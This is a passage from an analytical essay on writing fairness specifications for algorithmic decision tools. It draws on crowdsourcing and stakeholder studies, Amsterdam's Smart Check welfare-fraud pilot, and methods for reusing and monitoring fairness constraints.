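Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two defendants with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The researchers then found the weights that made each participant's answers most likely. They chose 25 questions because simulations showed that this was enough to recover the weights with about 90% accuracy, if people do judge this way.

If a participant judged what a defendant deserves only by whether the defendant reoffends, and judged benefit only by the prediction, the result would be equalised odds. The experiment therefore tests whether people hold these assumptions.

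The 90 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their average weights were:

| Feature of the defendant | Deserving leniency | Benefiting from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| More prior offences | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Male | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Not white | +0.11 | +0.06 |
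| Predicted to reoffend | Not shown | −0.43 |

Suppose one defendant faces a felony charge but will not reoffend, and another faces a lesser charge but will reoffend. By the formula above, a person with the average weights would judge the first more deserving 48% of the time. Under equalised odds, however, only the outcome counts, so the first would have the stronger claim.

Some participants objected that nobody knows at sentencing who will reoffend, and one ignored the information about reoffending because the two defendants' other data were the same. Their view resembles Grant's view that a defendant's claim to release depends on present risk. Averaging their answers with everyone else's would hide this objection to the justifier.

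Most participants said that race and gender should not affect the decision, yet on average they judged non-white and female defendants more deserving of leniency. One participant wanted to be lenient because of the large number of minorities in prison. These answers are consistent if people meant that race should not count against anyone. In the formula, however, race becomes both a circumstance and part of desert. The formula then treats a non-white defendant as equally deserving as a white defendant with a slightly less serious record, and requires the two to have equal prospects. An author who gets this result should ask the participants whether they accept it.

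Yaghini and colleagues also report that their formula equalised benefits between groups better than existing fairness methods. This is unsurprising, because they measured benefits using the weights they had estimated. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and do not recommend settling moral questions by crowdsourcing.

### Similar defendants and acceptable gaps

Individual fairness requires someone to supply a measure of similarity. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asked people which defendants are similar and how far their risk scores may differ. The paper also includes theorems on how far a model's scores must move when such a standard changes.

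In the first study, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. They saw each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, and said whether a risk tool should treat the two similarly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. If the annotators had called half of the pairs in each group similar, two annotators chosen at random would have agreed about 77% of the time for the Black defendants and 76% for the white defendants.

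Shah then fitted a similarity measure to the majority vote on each pair, so a six-to-four vote had the same effect as a unanimous one. Ties counted as "not similar", which leaves the pair without protection. That rule is a value assumption, and a specification that uses the measure should state it.

The second study recruited 30 Black and 30 white respondents. Each judged 200 pairs of defendants of their own race, making 12,000 judgements in total. For each pair, respondents saw two supposedly similar defendants with their risk scores and said whether the difference in scores was acceptable. The median respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the Black panel, and about 6 points in the white panel.

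These figures do not establish that the two communities have different standards. Shah also calculated the largest gap each respondent would accept at least 90% of the time, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between the panels' medians included zero. The middle half of these limits ranged from 2 to 10 points in the Black panel and from 3.5 to 18 in the white panel, so they varied more within each panel than between the panels. The panels also judged different defendants, which could produce a difference.

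The instructions told respondents that the community's standard had already established that the defendants were similar, but this standard came from a model fitted to ten annotators' votes. Respondents could answer only "acceptable" or "not acceptable", so anyone who thought two defendants were not alike had no separate way to say so.

Asking people only about scores can also produce limits that are easy to satisfy without helping anyone. Shah moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 50. This eliminated all observed violations of the respondents' limits, but no score crossed the cut-off of 50, so a court using that cut-off would have detained the same people. An author should therefore ask about decisions as well as scores.

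### Letting people write the criteria

In an early attempt to discuss formal fairness criteria with the people concerned, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a tool for screening calls to a child-abuse hotline (*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*). Participants compared individual cases, then considered three criteria: ignoring the sensitive attribute, statistical parity and equalised odds. They slightly preferred equalised odds but agreed little about which individual cases the tool should treat alike.

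Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave people more of the choices that a data scientist normally makes. Thirty people without AI training examined a credit-scoring model with 20 features, such as age, savings and whether the applicant had given a telephone number. In sessions of nearly two hours, they chose the features for which the model should be fair, matched each with a criterion, and set a tolerance.

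The analysis covers 26 participants and 128 pairs of features and criteria. Participants chose six features on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 votes each, but 15 people also chose the telephone number, which the law does not protect. Twenty people used different criteria for different features. The most common criterion was counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same when a feature, such as a person's age, changes.

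Their tolerances were strict, averaging 3.2% for equalised odds between foreign and other workers, compared with the 10% or 20% that developers and lawyers often use. But the researchers had asked for "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept" without mentioning the possible downsides of a strict limit. Such a limit may also be impossible to test, since the margin of error for the company in the hiring example was about 7 points. Reviewers should know this before they choose a limit.

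The other four participants wanted the bank to consider only whether applicants could afford the loan. The researchers excluded them from the analysis because none of the criteria on offer fit their view. An author checking a real specification should not exclude such people, since those who reject all the available criteria may have found the most serious problem.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by asking 18 people to explain fairness in their own words before showing them any criteria. A researcher then helped each person turn the explanation into something measurable, using software that could test the credit model immediately. When the software did not support an idea, the researcher wrote new code during the session.

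The participants produced 47 criteria. Only 15 of them already existed, eight combined existing criteria, and six were new measures of outcomes. The other 18, written by 12 people, concerned how the model reached its decisions. One participant required that gender and age have no influence and that credit history matter more than any other feature. This rule belongs with the acceptable causes in an extended specification.

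Nine people wanted to keep certain features out of the model. Gender can still influence the result through other features after it is removed, so an engineer should ask whether these people object to the model using gender data or to gender affecting the result.

### What experts and affected people know

Few experts can check a whole specification. In the hiring example, a psychologist can say whether the practical test is equally accurate for women and men, a lawyer can say which causes of a difference are lawful, and a recruiter knows what happens after an interview. Experts also see many cases, including some with different outcomes from the ones an affected person remembers. A rejected applicant, for example, cannot tell from one rejection whether a model rejects women who are fit for the job more often than men who are.

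Affected people know about consequences that experts may not record. Cheng and colleagues describe a proposal to change school start times in Boston to reduce bus costs and improve racial equity. Its designers overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools, especially poorer parents with inflexible jobs. Any of these parents could have pointed out the problem without understanding the algorithm behind the proposal.

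People outside an affected group may find it hard to guess what its members think. Dong and colleagues presented a representative sample of 987 Americans with a choice between a public servant who takes eight weeks to decide a welfare claim and an AI program that is faster but wrongly rejects more people. Some participants rated their own preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), while others guessed how the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would answer. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points on average.

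The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,462 people in the UK, about half of them claimants, and paid participants for accurate guesses. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were not significantly wrong. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release that relates the study to Amsterdam's suspended welfare-fraud tool, describes the result as an overestimate of claimants' trust in AI, although the ratings measured which decision-maker people preferred.

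The errors are small on a 100-point scale, and the study did not test caseworkers, who may guess better than the public. Still, the errors are a good reason to ask claimants directly instead of relying on others to speak for them.

The author also has to decide who counts as affected. In the 2025 credit study by Luo and colleagues, the participants represented potential borrowers, but only 14 of the 30 had ever applied for a loan, and all but one had a university degree. The people affected by a hiring model include applicants it rejected and people who never applied because they expected rejection. For a bail tool, they include defendants, their families, and people whom a wrongly released defendant might harm.

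### Recording disagreement

Suppose half of the reviewers of the hiring specification would tolerate a gap of 10 percentage points and the other half would tolerate 20. Nobody proposed the average, 15. If the author records both positions, a test showing that the gap is below 10 points satisfies everyone. If the test can only show that the gap is below 15, the head of recruitment, who is responsible for the value judgements, has to decide whether to use the model and has to explain the decision to those who wanted 10.

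Averages also depend on who takes part. In the experiment by Yaghini and colleagues, liberals gave defendants' race a weight of 0.16 in judging who deserved leniency, and conservatives gave it 0.01. The overall average was 0.11, largely because 65% of participants were liberal and 24% were conservative. The researchers also tried a second method, which assumes that each person's weights are a noisy version of a view that society shares. It gave prior offences a much larger weight. Someone with a minority view would dispute the assumption that disagreement is noise.

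A small group's views may have little effect on an average. Claimants made up about a fifth of the representative American sample and were 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The overall average was therefore about 1 point below the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points above the claimants'.

For each disputed entry, the author should record how many people in each group took each position, and why. The reasons show whether people disagree about a fact, which the company can investigate, or about a value. A view should not prevail if acting on it would violate someone's basic rights, however many people hold it, but the record should still show who overruled it and why.

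### Informed assent and rubber stamps

A reviewer can approve an entry without understanding it. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers, who used a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies. The researchers used invented data with known biases so they could check the participants' answers.

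Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. On a separate test of understanding, the median score was 40% before participants used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Scores on this test did not predict who would find the worst-off group, but time spent on the task did. The dashboard prominently displays the groups with the worst scores, so people can point to one without knowing what those scores mean.

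Participants' confidence that they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26), but more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Mistakes are easy for anyone to make, and the paper itself contains one. It defines the impact ratio so that a low value suggests discrimination, but later calls it a misunderstanding to believe that a high ratio means the algorithm is fair.

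People can do much better with more help. In the 2026 credit study by Luo and colleagues, participants averaged 89% on a test after about an hour and a half with a researcher. This score is not directly comparable with the dashboard score, because the credit test was multiple choice and most of the questions about the dashboard were open-ended. Participants in the credit study could therefore recognise answers they might not have been able to produce.

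Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension checks into such tools. For the hiring specification, the author could ask reviewers how many more fit women might miss an interview each year if the tolerance rose from 10 to 15 percentage points. With 400 fit women applying, the answer is 20. The author could also include a deliberate mistake, such as saying that a 10-point gap affects only 10 of these women, and see whether reviewers correct it to 40. A reviewer who misses the mistake needs a better explanation before their approval counts as informed.

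Reviewers need the power to change a specification as well as an understanding of it. Gibin and colleagues describe several degrees of participation, ranging from consulting people only to improve the user's experience to involving them throughout the project and letting them help decide what the system is for. They also warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation keeps control while appearing to share it. A specification should therefore list the objections that reviewers raised and the changes that followed. If reviewers had no opportunity to reject an entry, their signatures do not show that they agreed with it.

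### Expert authority and the democratic objection

Deng and Varzi have domain experts supply the moral meaning of a constraint. The case for this is strongest where a judgement depends on facts that take years to learn, such as how detention affects a defendant's job or how police records come about. Experts can also apply the same standard across many cases, whereas the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed agreed little about individual cases. Another argument for using experts is that popular opinion can be hostile to the people a constraint is meant to protect. Yaghini and colleagues insist that a simple majority should not determine a minority's rights.

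The democratic objection is that expertise about facts does not give someone authority over values. A psychologist's claim that a test is equally accurate for women and men can be shown to be false, and a record of such claims shows how far to trust the psychologist. There is no comparable way to show that a psychologist is better than an electrician at judging whether equally fit applicants have an equal claim to an interview. Experts may also work for the organisation that uses the model and share its interests. People who must live under a rule also have a claim to a say in it, even if their involvement does not improve the rule.

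The objection supports giving affected people a direct part in the value judgements, within the limits of the law and basic rights, and making a named person accountable for the final choice. It does not justify putting every entry to a vote, because some affected groups, such as welfare claimants, would be heavily outnumbered. Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who understand the metrics. That is reasonable for questions about what a metric shows, but someone who misreads a ratio may still know better than the other participants how losing a job affected their family.

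An entry's label can also determine who has authority over it. For example, "an unfit applicant loses little" combines a fact about wages with a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. If the author labels the whole entry a factual claim, experts end up making that judgement even though nobody decided they should. Affected people therefore need the right to challenge the label as well as the entry.

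## Testing the specification in use and in a new setting

Amsterdam let representatives of welfare clients challenge the assumptions behind Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and then tested the model on real applications. The city developed it from 2019 to 2023 and justified its fairness constraint on the grounds that needless investigations do harm. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw could also examine the results. They obtained several versions of the model, and city staff ran the journalists' tests on the confidential data.

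### Smart Check's value assumption

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to an investigator, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Its stated aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone overpaid has to return the money.

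The city had reason to be careful, because an algorithm had played a part in a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Smart Check's designers chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Any application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

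The city chose an equal false positive share as its fairness constraint, so that wrongly flagged people would make up the same proportion of every group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, officials considered how an investigation affects someone who has done nothing wrong, and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected equal false discovery rates because they thought these focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. As the earlier derivation showed, an equal false positive share treats all members of a group as having an equal claim, including those whose applications do need investigating.

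The false positive share is also easier to measure. The city can calculate it from the size of each group and the results for the applications that the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order, which it could learn only by investigating some of them.

### The clients' objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised them to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, which published an account of the consultation, lists three concerns:

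- Variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables and continued. That answered part of the first objection, but no change to the model's error rates could answer the second. The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the model would therefore process the data of 970 honest people to look for 30 dishonest ones, however evenly its errors were distributed. The city could reply that caseworkers already examine every application, but the dispute is about whether the goal justifies the method, and the council had no power to reject that part of the plan.

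Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion in that group". The elected city council had little influence either. Its members learned of Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### What the four rates imply

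Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants, and the other three figures are worse for non-Dutch applicants. By the city's criterion, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, who were 1.29 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

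Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group whose applications did not warrant investigation. This proportion is 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 divided by 43.88) and 53.0% for Dutch applicants (13.70 divided by 25.86).

If the city had satisfied its constraint exactly by reducing the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Among people who should not have been flagged, non-Dutch applicants would therefore have faced a considerably higher risk. If the city had instead equalised the false positive rates at 26%, 10.4% of all non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, and the Dutch group would have carried the larger burden.

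These calculations depend on who is in the sample. About 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the whole welfare population. The sample therefore contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than the city normally sees. Among ordinary applicants, the choice between the two criteria might hardly matter. If 8% of one group and 6% of the other warranted investigation, an equal false positive share of 13.70% would mean false positive rates of 14.9% and 14.6%. An author should therefore calculate the rates for the population in which the tool will operate before asking reviewers to choose a criterion.

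### From the first model to the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' mistakes instead affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

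The data scientists reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data and 45 of 100 Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". A standard version of the method gives investigation-worthy cases a weight of 0.88 for non-Western applicants and 1.17 for Western applicants. The other cases get weights of 1.19 and 0.86, respectively. The weighted proportion of investigation-worthy cases is then 52.5% in both groups, so a model trained on these data is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with risk. Anyone who uses this method should state whether they believe that the recorded difference is false, or that the model should not reflect it even if it is real.

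Reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Such a trade-off is not mathematically guaranteed, although Lighthouse Reports says it is. The theorems show that when base rates differ, the criteria cannot all hold exactly, but two gaps can shrink together if both disadvantage the same group. In Amsterdam, the two gaps disadvantaged opposite groups. If the non-Dutch false positive share fell from 17.68% to 13.70% with no loss of correct flags, the non-Dutch false discovery rate would fall from 33% to 28%, further below the Dutch rate of 40%.

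Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. The journalists later found a related problem that the city had not checked for. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that difference.

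Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding the ones that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, judged it "both biased and ineffective".

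The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may differ partly because they use different denominators. If caseworkers flag 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and the model flags 150, 80 of them wrongly, the share of wrong flags falls from 55% to 53%, but 25 more people are wrongly flagged.

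The city may have found the bias analysis inconclusive because the pilot was small. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher risk for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be about 3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of about 4, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

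De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's test had found that their mistakes also affected some groups more than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision and left their bias in place.

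### Values, labels, threshold and population

The value assumption was precise enough for the city to discover that its model violated it, which is a good reason to write such assumptions down. But it was incomplete, because the city corrected the model for nationality without settling which other groups mattered. The constraint also counted flags, although the city's reason for it concerned investigations. According to the Algorithm Register, an employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flags 140 of every 1,000 people in each group, and employees dismiss half of the wrong flags for Dutch applicants but only a quarter for non-Dutch applicants. Then 70 Dutch and 105 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 face a needless investigation, even though the model satisfies the constraint.

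The condition for continuing was also a problem, because no finite test can rule out discrimination with certainty. Caseworkers could not have met the condition either. If the city had set a tolerance in advance, as the hiring specification does, it could have calculated how many applications the pilot needed and held caseworkers to the same limit.

The labels were unreliable because the city's definition of "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective judgement. They also covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate, which could explain why a model trained on caseworkers' cases acquired the opposite bias to theirs. In a hypothetical example, there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with 50 investigation-worthy applications in each group. Caseworkers find 40 of the 50 in each group, but also send 45 Dutch and 27 non-Dutch applicants to investigators without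 good reason. In the records, 40 of 85 Dutch cases (47%) and 40 of 67 non-Dutch cases (60%) are investigation-worthy. A model trained on these records would associate features common among non-Dutch applicants with risk, although both groups have the same rate of investigation-worthy applications and the caseworkers were harder on the Dutch. Nobody has established that this happened in Amsterdam, but the published figures imply the same percentages.

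The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose the proportion was half in training and is 7% among live applications, and that the two populations differ in no other way. By Bayes' rule, the live odds that an application with a given score is investigation-worthy are then 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, times the training odds. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 in the training data but about 0.096 in the live data, a probability of 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

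Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold. That would not necessarily have removed the bias, because a higher threshold can reduce wrongful flags by different amounts in different groups.

A change in population may also have contributed to the reversal, since the data scientists chose their weights using past investigations and the pilot scored new applications over a few months of 2023. The reversal may also have been due to chance, or investigators may have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences. The journalists could not determine the cause. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers, because the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot. Assigning a random portion of the applications to caseworkers would have shown whether their mistakes had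 changed over the same months.

### Reusing a constraint elsewhere

Software engineers like to build systems from modules that others can reuse without knowing how they work inside. A programmer can add a standard learning method with a single line of code, and some fairness software is a "wrapper" that fits around any model. Deng and Varzi argue that this habit is incompatible with fairness that depends on context. A hiring system that equalises false positive rates may satisfy every moral assumption made for hiring, but developers cannot expect it to remain fair when they reuse it in criminal justice.

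*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, describes five "abstraction traps". In the portability trap, a designer fails to see that a solution made for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another.

De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a tool might use much of the same data on income and assets, but its errors would have different consequences. A false positive would be an offer of help to someone who isn't eligible, while a false negative would leave someone without money they are owed. Equalising the false positive share would spread a trivial inconvenience evenly and ignore the serious harm. The city would have more reason to require equal true positive rates, so that eligible people in every group have the same chance of an offer.

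Deng and Varzi therefore overstate the conflict when they call modularity and context-sensitive fairness mutually exclusive. The same code can calculate the false positive share for both tools. The entries on consequences, the justifier, the data and the tolerance need new evidence and new reviewers. An extended specification makes it easier to see which of these entries no longer apply.

The same correction method can also have different effects in different settings, even when the goal stays the same. Narla applied Fairlearn's group-specific cut-offs to models in eight evaluations using seven data sources. One version of the method, meant to achieve statistical parity, narrowed the gap in positive predictions for 9 of the 14 models that started with a gap of more than 20 percentage points. In data on law students, for example, one model's gap fell from 35 points to 3. Three of the four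 models that started with a gap of less than 5 points got worse.

Most of the failures among the 14 models came from how the gap was measured. It was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups, and the COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the method helped 13 of the 14 models. The remaining model improved when Narla chose its cut-offs using data the model had not seen in training. A specification should therefore include a minimum group size for each test and another way to check for unfairness to people in smaller groups.

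There is weaker evidence that the method harms models that are already nearly fair. All four of those models predicted loan defaults. The three increases were between 0.1 and 2.2 points, and every gap remained far below the 10 points that researchers often accept.

A more worrying result came from consumer lending. One model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, and the correction made the rates almost equal. But the corrected model predicted that about 40% of each quarter of borrowers would default, up from under 4%, when about 20% did. A lender that relied on it would reject at least ten times as many people as one that relied on the original. Narla also changed the rule for choosing cut-offs, so the parity constraint was not the only cause. A reviewer who saw only the ratio between the groups would have missed the increase in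 predicted defaults.

Narla trained and tested each model within its own field, so the experiment shows what happens when engineers reuse a method, not when they move a finished model to a new setting, as a city might if it bought Smart Check from Amsterdam.

### How far scores must move

When an engineer moves a finished model to a new community, that community may have a different fairness standard. Shah calculates how much the model's scores would have to change to meet it. The measure applies to individual fairness, where a standard lists pairs of similar people and sets the largest acceptable gap between the scores of each pair. It equals the largest change to any one person's score when the engineer adjusts the scores to keep that largest change as small as possible.

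Suppose two similar people are scored from 0 to 1, and the old standard allows a gap of 0.4 between their scores while the new one allows 0.1. In the worst case, the old scores are 0 and 0.4. The engineer can split the required 0.3 reduction equally between the two people by moving the scores to 0.15 and 0.25, so each score changes by 0.15. Switching from the new standard to the old one requires no change, because any two scores within 0.1 of each other are also within 0.4.

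For larger groups, write G(u, v) for the largest gap that a standard allows between persons u and v. This includes limits that follow from chains of comparisons. If A and B may differ by 0.1, and B and C by 0.1, then A and C may differ by at most 0.2. The cost of moving from the old standard to the new one is:

D(old → new) = ½ × the largest value of G_old(u, v) − G_new(u, v) over all pairs, or 0 if no value is positive

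A small change in the standard can require much larger changes in scores when similar defendants form a chain. Suppose ten defendants form a chain in which each is similar only to the next, and the permitted gap between neighbors' scores falls from 6 points to 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first and last defendants' scores could previously differ by 54 points and can now differ by only 36, so some scores may have to move by 9 points.

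Keeping the old standard while adopting a new one can require larger changes to people's scores. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the old standard allows neighbours to differ by at most 1/3. A new standard allows a difference of only 1/6 between the first and second person, and between the third and fourth. Moving each of these pairs closer together can meet the new standard without changing any score by more than 1/12, but it widens the middle gap to 1/2, which breaks the old standard. Scores of 1/6, 1/3, 2/3 and 5/6 satisfy both standards, but the largest change is then 1/6.

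If the engineer does not know whether the community wants the stricter limit for the two outer pairs or for the middle pair, the scores must satisfy both possible limits. They become 1/4, 5/12, 7/12 and 3/4, and the cost rises to 1/4, three times the cost of either new standard alone. Asking the community before changing the model can therefore avoid much unnecessary change. Shah proves that, with n people, the cost of committing in advance can be up to n − 1 times the cost of waiting for the answer.

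The measure also limits how many decisions can change. If no score changes by more than 0.15 and the cut-off is 0.5, only people with scores between 0.35 and 0.65 can receive a different decision. An author can count these people before agreeing to the move.

A cost of 0 means only that the old scores satisfy the new standard. The new community might want larger differences between some people's scores or object to the decision itself. Shah's measure also takes the list of similar people as given, and it does not cover group constraints such as Amsterdam's.

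### When to check again

A tool's fairness can also change over time in the same setting. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service that Barcelona's public employment agency uses to find and shortlist candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Over that period, the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, so an audit of either the first or the last year alone would have given a poor picture of the other.

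Men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries women's shortlisting rate was 79% of men's. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data. Comparing error rates among recorded candidates could not have revealed their absence, so Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with official labour statistics. About a quarter of the records did not include gender, which makes even simple checks by gender less reliable.

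Monitoring can detect gradual changes between full reviews. Narla tested a method called CUSUM, which adds any part of a gap above 11 percentage points to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. With a gap of 14 points every month, the total grows by 3 points a month and the alarm is raised in the fourth month. A gap of 25 points triggers the alarm at once.

In a simulation with 21 corrected models, the monitor quickly flagged nine that had never met the 10-point limit, and later flagged five that had met it and then deteriorated. It missed one whose gap rose from 1 point to about 13, because the gap did not stay above the limit long enough. Choosing the monitor's settings involves a value judgement about how long people should bear a gap above the limit, so the choice belongs in the tolerance entry.

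Some changes should prompt a check before any gap appears:

| Change | Entries to check again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool moves from past records to live cases, or to another place | Population, trust in the data, cut-off, tolerance | Smart Check's training data contained far more investigation-worthy cases than ordinary applications did |
| The decision has new consequences | Consequences, justifier, formula | A city begins to suspend payments during investigations |
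| Engineers retrain or reweight the model, or change its cut-off | Formula, for every group listed | Reweighting widened Smart Check's gap for parents |
| Staff begin to label cases differently | Trust in the data | New instructions change what counts as investigation-worthy |
| The people affected adopt a different standard | Value judgements, tolerance | A community accepts a gap of 4 points instead of 6 |
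| Someone reports a harm or a group that the specification omits | Groups, consequences | A welfare adviser notices that many wrongly flagged clients are parents |

The review date is still needed because some changes go unnoticed, but an annual audit can become a formality. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites research that found only 5% of the employers covered had published a report, and 96% of the published audits showed passing results. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are in use. Under changes agreed in May 2026, the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027.

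An organisation that buys its software may not know when a check is due. Barcelona's agency used a commercial search platform and could not see how it matched or ranked candidates, so the vendor could have changed the ranking without the agency knowing. A buyer's contract should therefore require the vendor to announce such changes in advance and provide enough data to repeat the tests.

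## What stated assumptions cannot settle

Regular testing can reveal that an entry in a specification has become false, but some objections apply even when every entry is accurate. One is that the entries themselves need interpreting. Deng and Varzi add a clause to their constraint because a formula does not determine its own meaning, but neither does the clause. "Long-run diversity" could refer to the people hired this year or to those still employed in ten years, and to the whole firm or to each department. An author can add a sentence to settle this, but a critic can then ask what that sentence means.

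### Where interpretation ends

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made this regress famous by observing that any course of action can follow a given rule under some interpretation of it. Fish and Stark (2021) take a related view of design in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*. They treat values as hypotheses that designers test against a situation, and they agree with earlier critics that values cannot "be used as pre-established formulas". They contrast this with methods in which designers first identify a value and then apply it, as if understanding a value and using it were separate tasks.

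Courts face the same problem and usually handle it. Title VII does not define "business necessity", so a court chooses an interpretation, explains why and sets a precedent, and it has to answer only the questions the case raises. A specification can work the same way. In the hiring specification, "fit" means holding an electrician's licence and passing the practical test. If an applicant's licence expired last week, the lead engineer, who is responsible for that definition, can decide whether it counts and add the decision to the entry. The regress is harmless here because each clause leaves less to dispute. The full specification states whether a positive prediction leads to a job or to jail, which the formula alone does not, and leaves open smaller questions such as what to do about expired licences.

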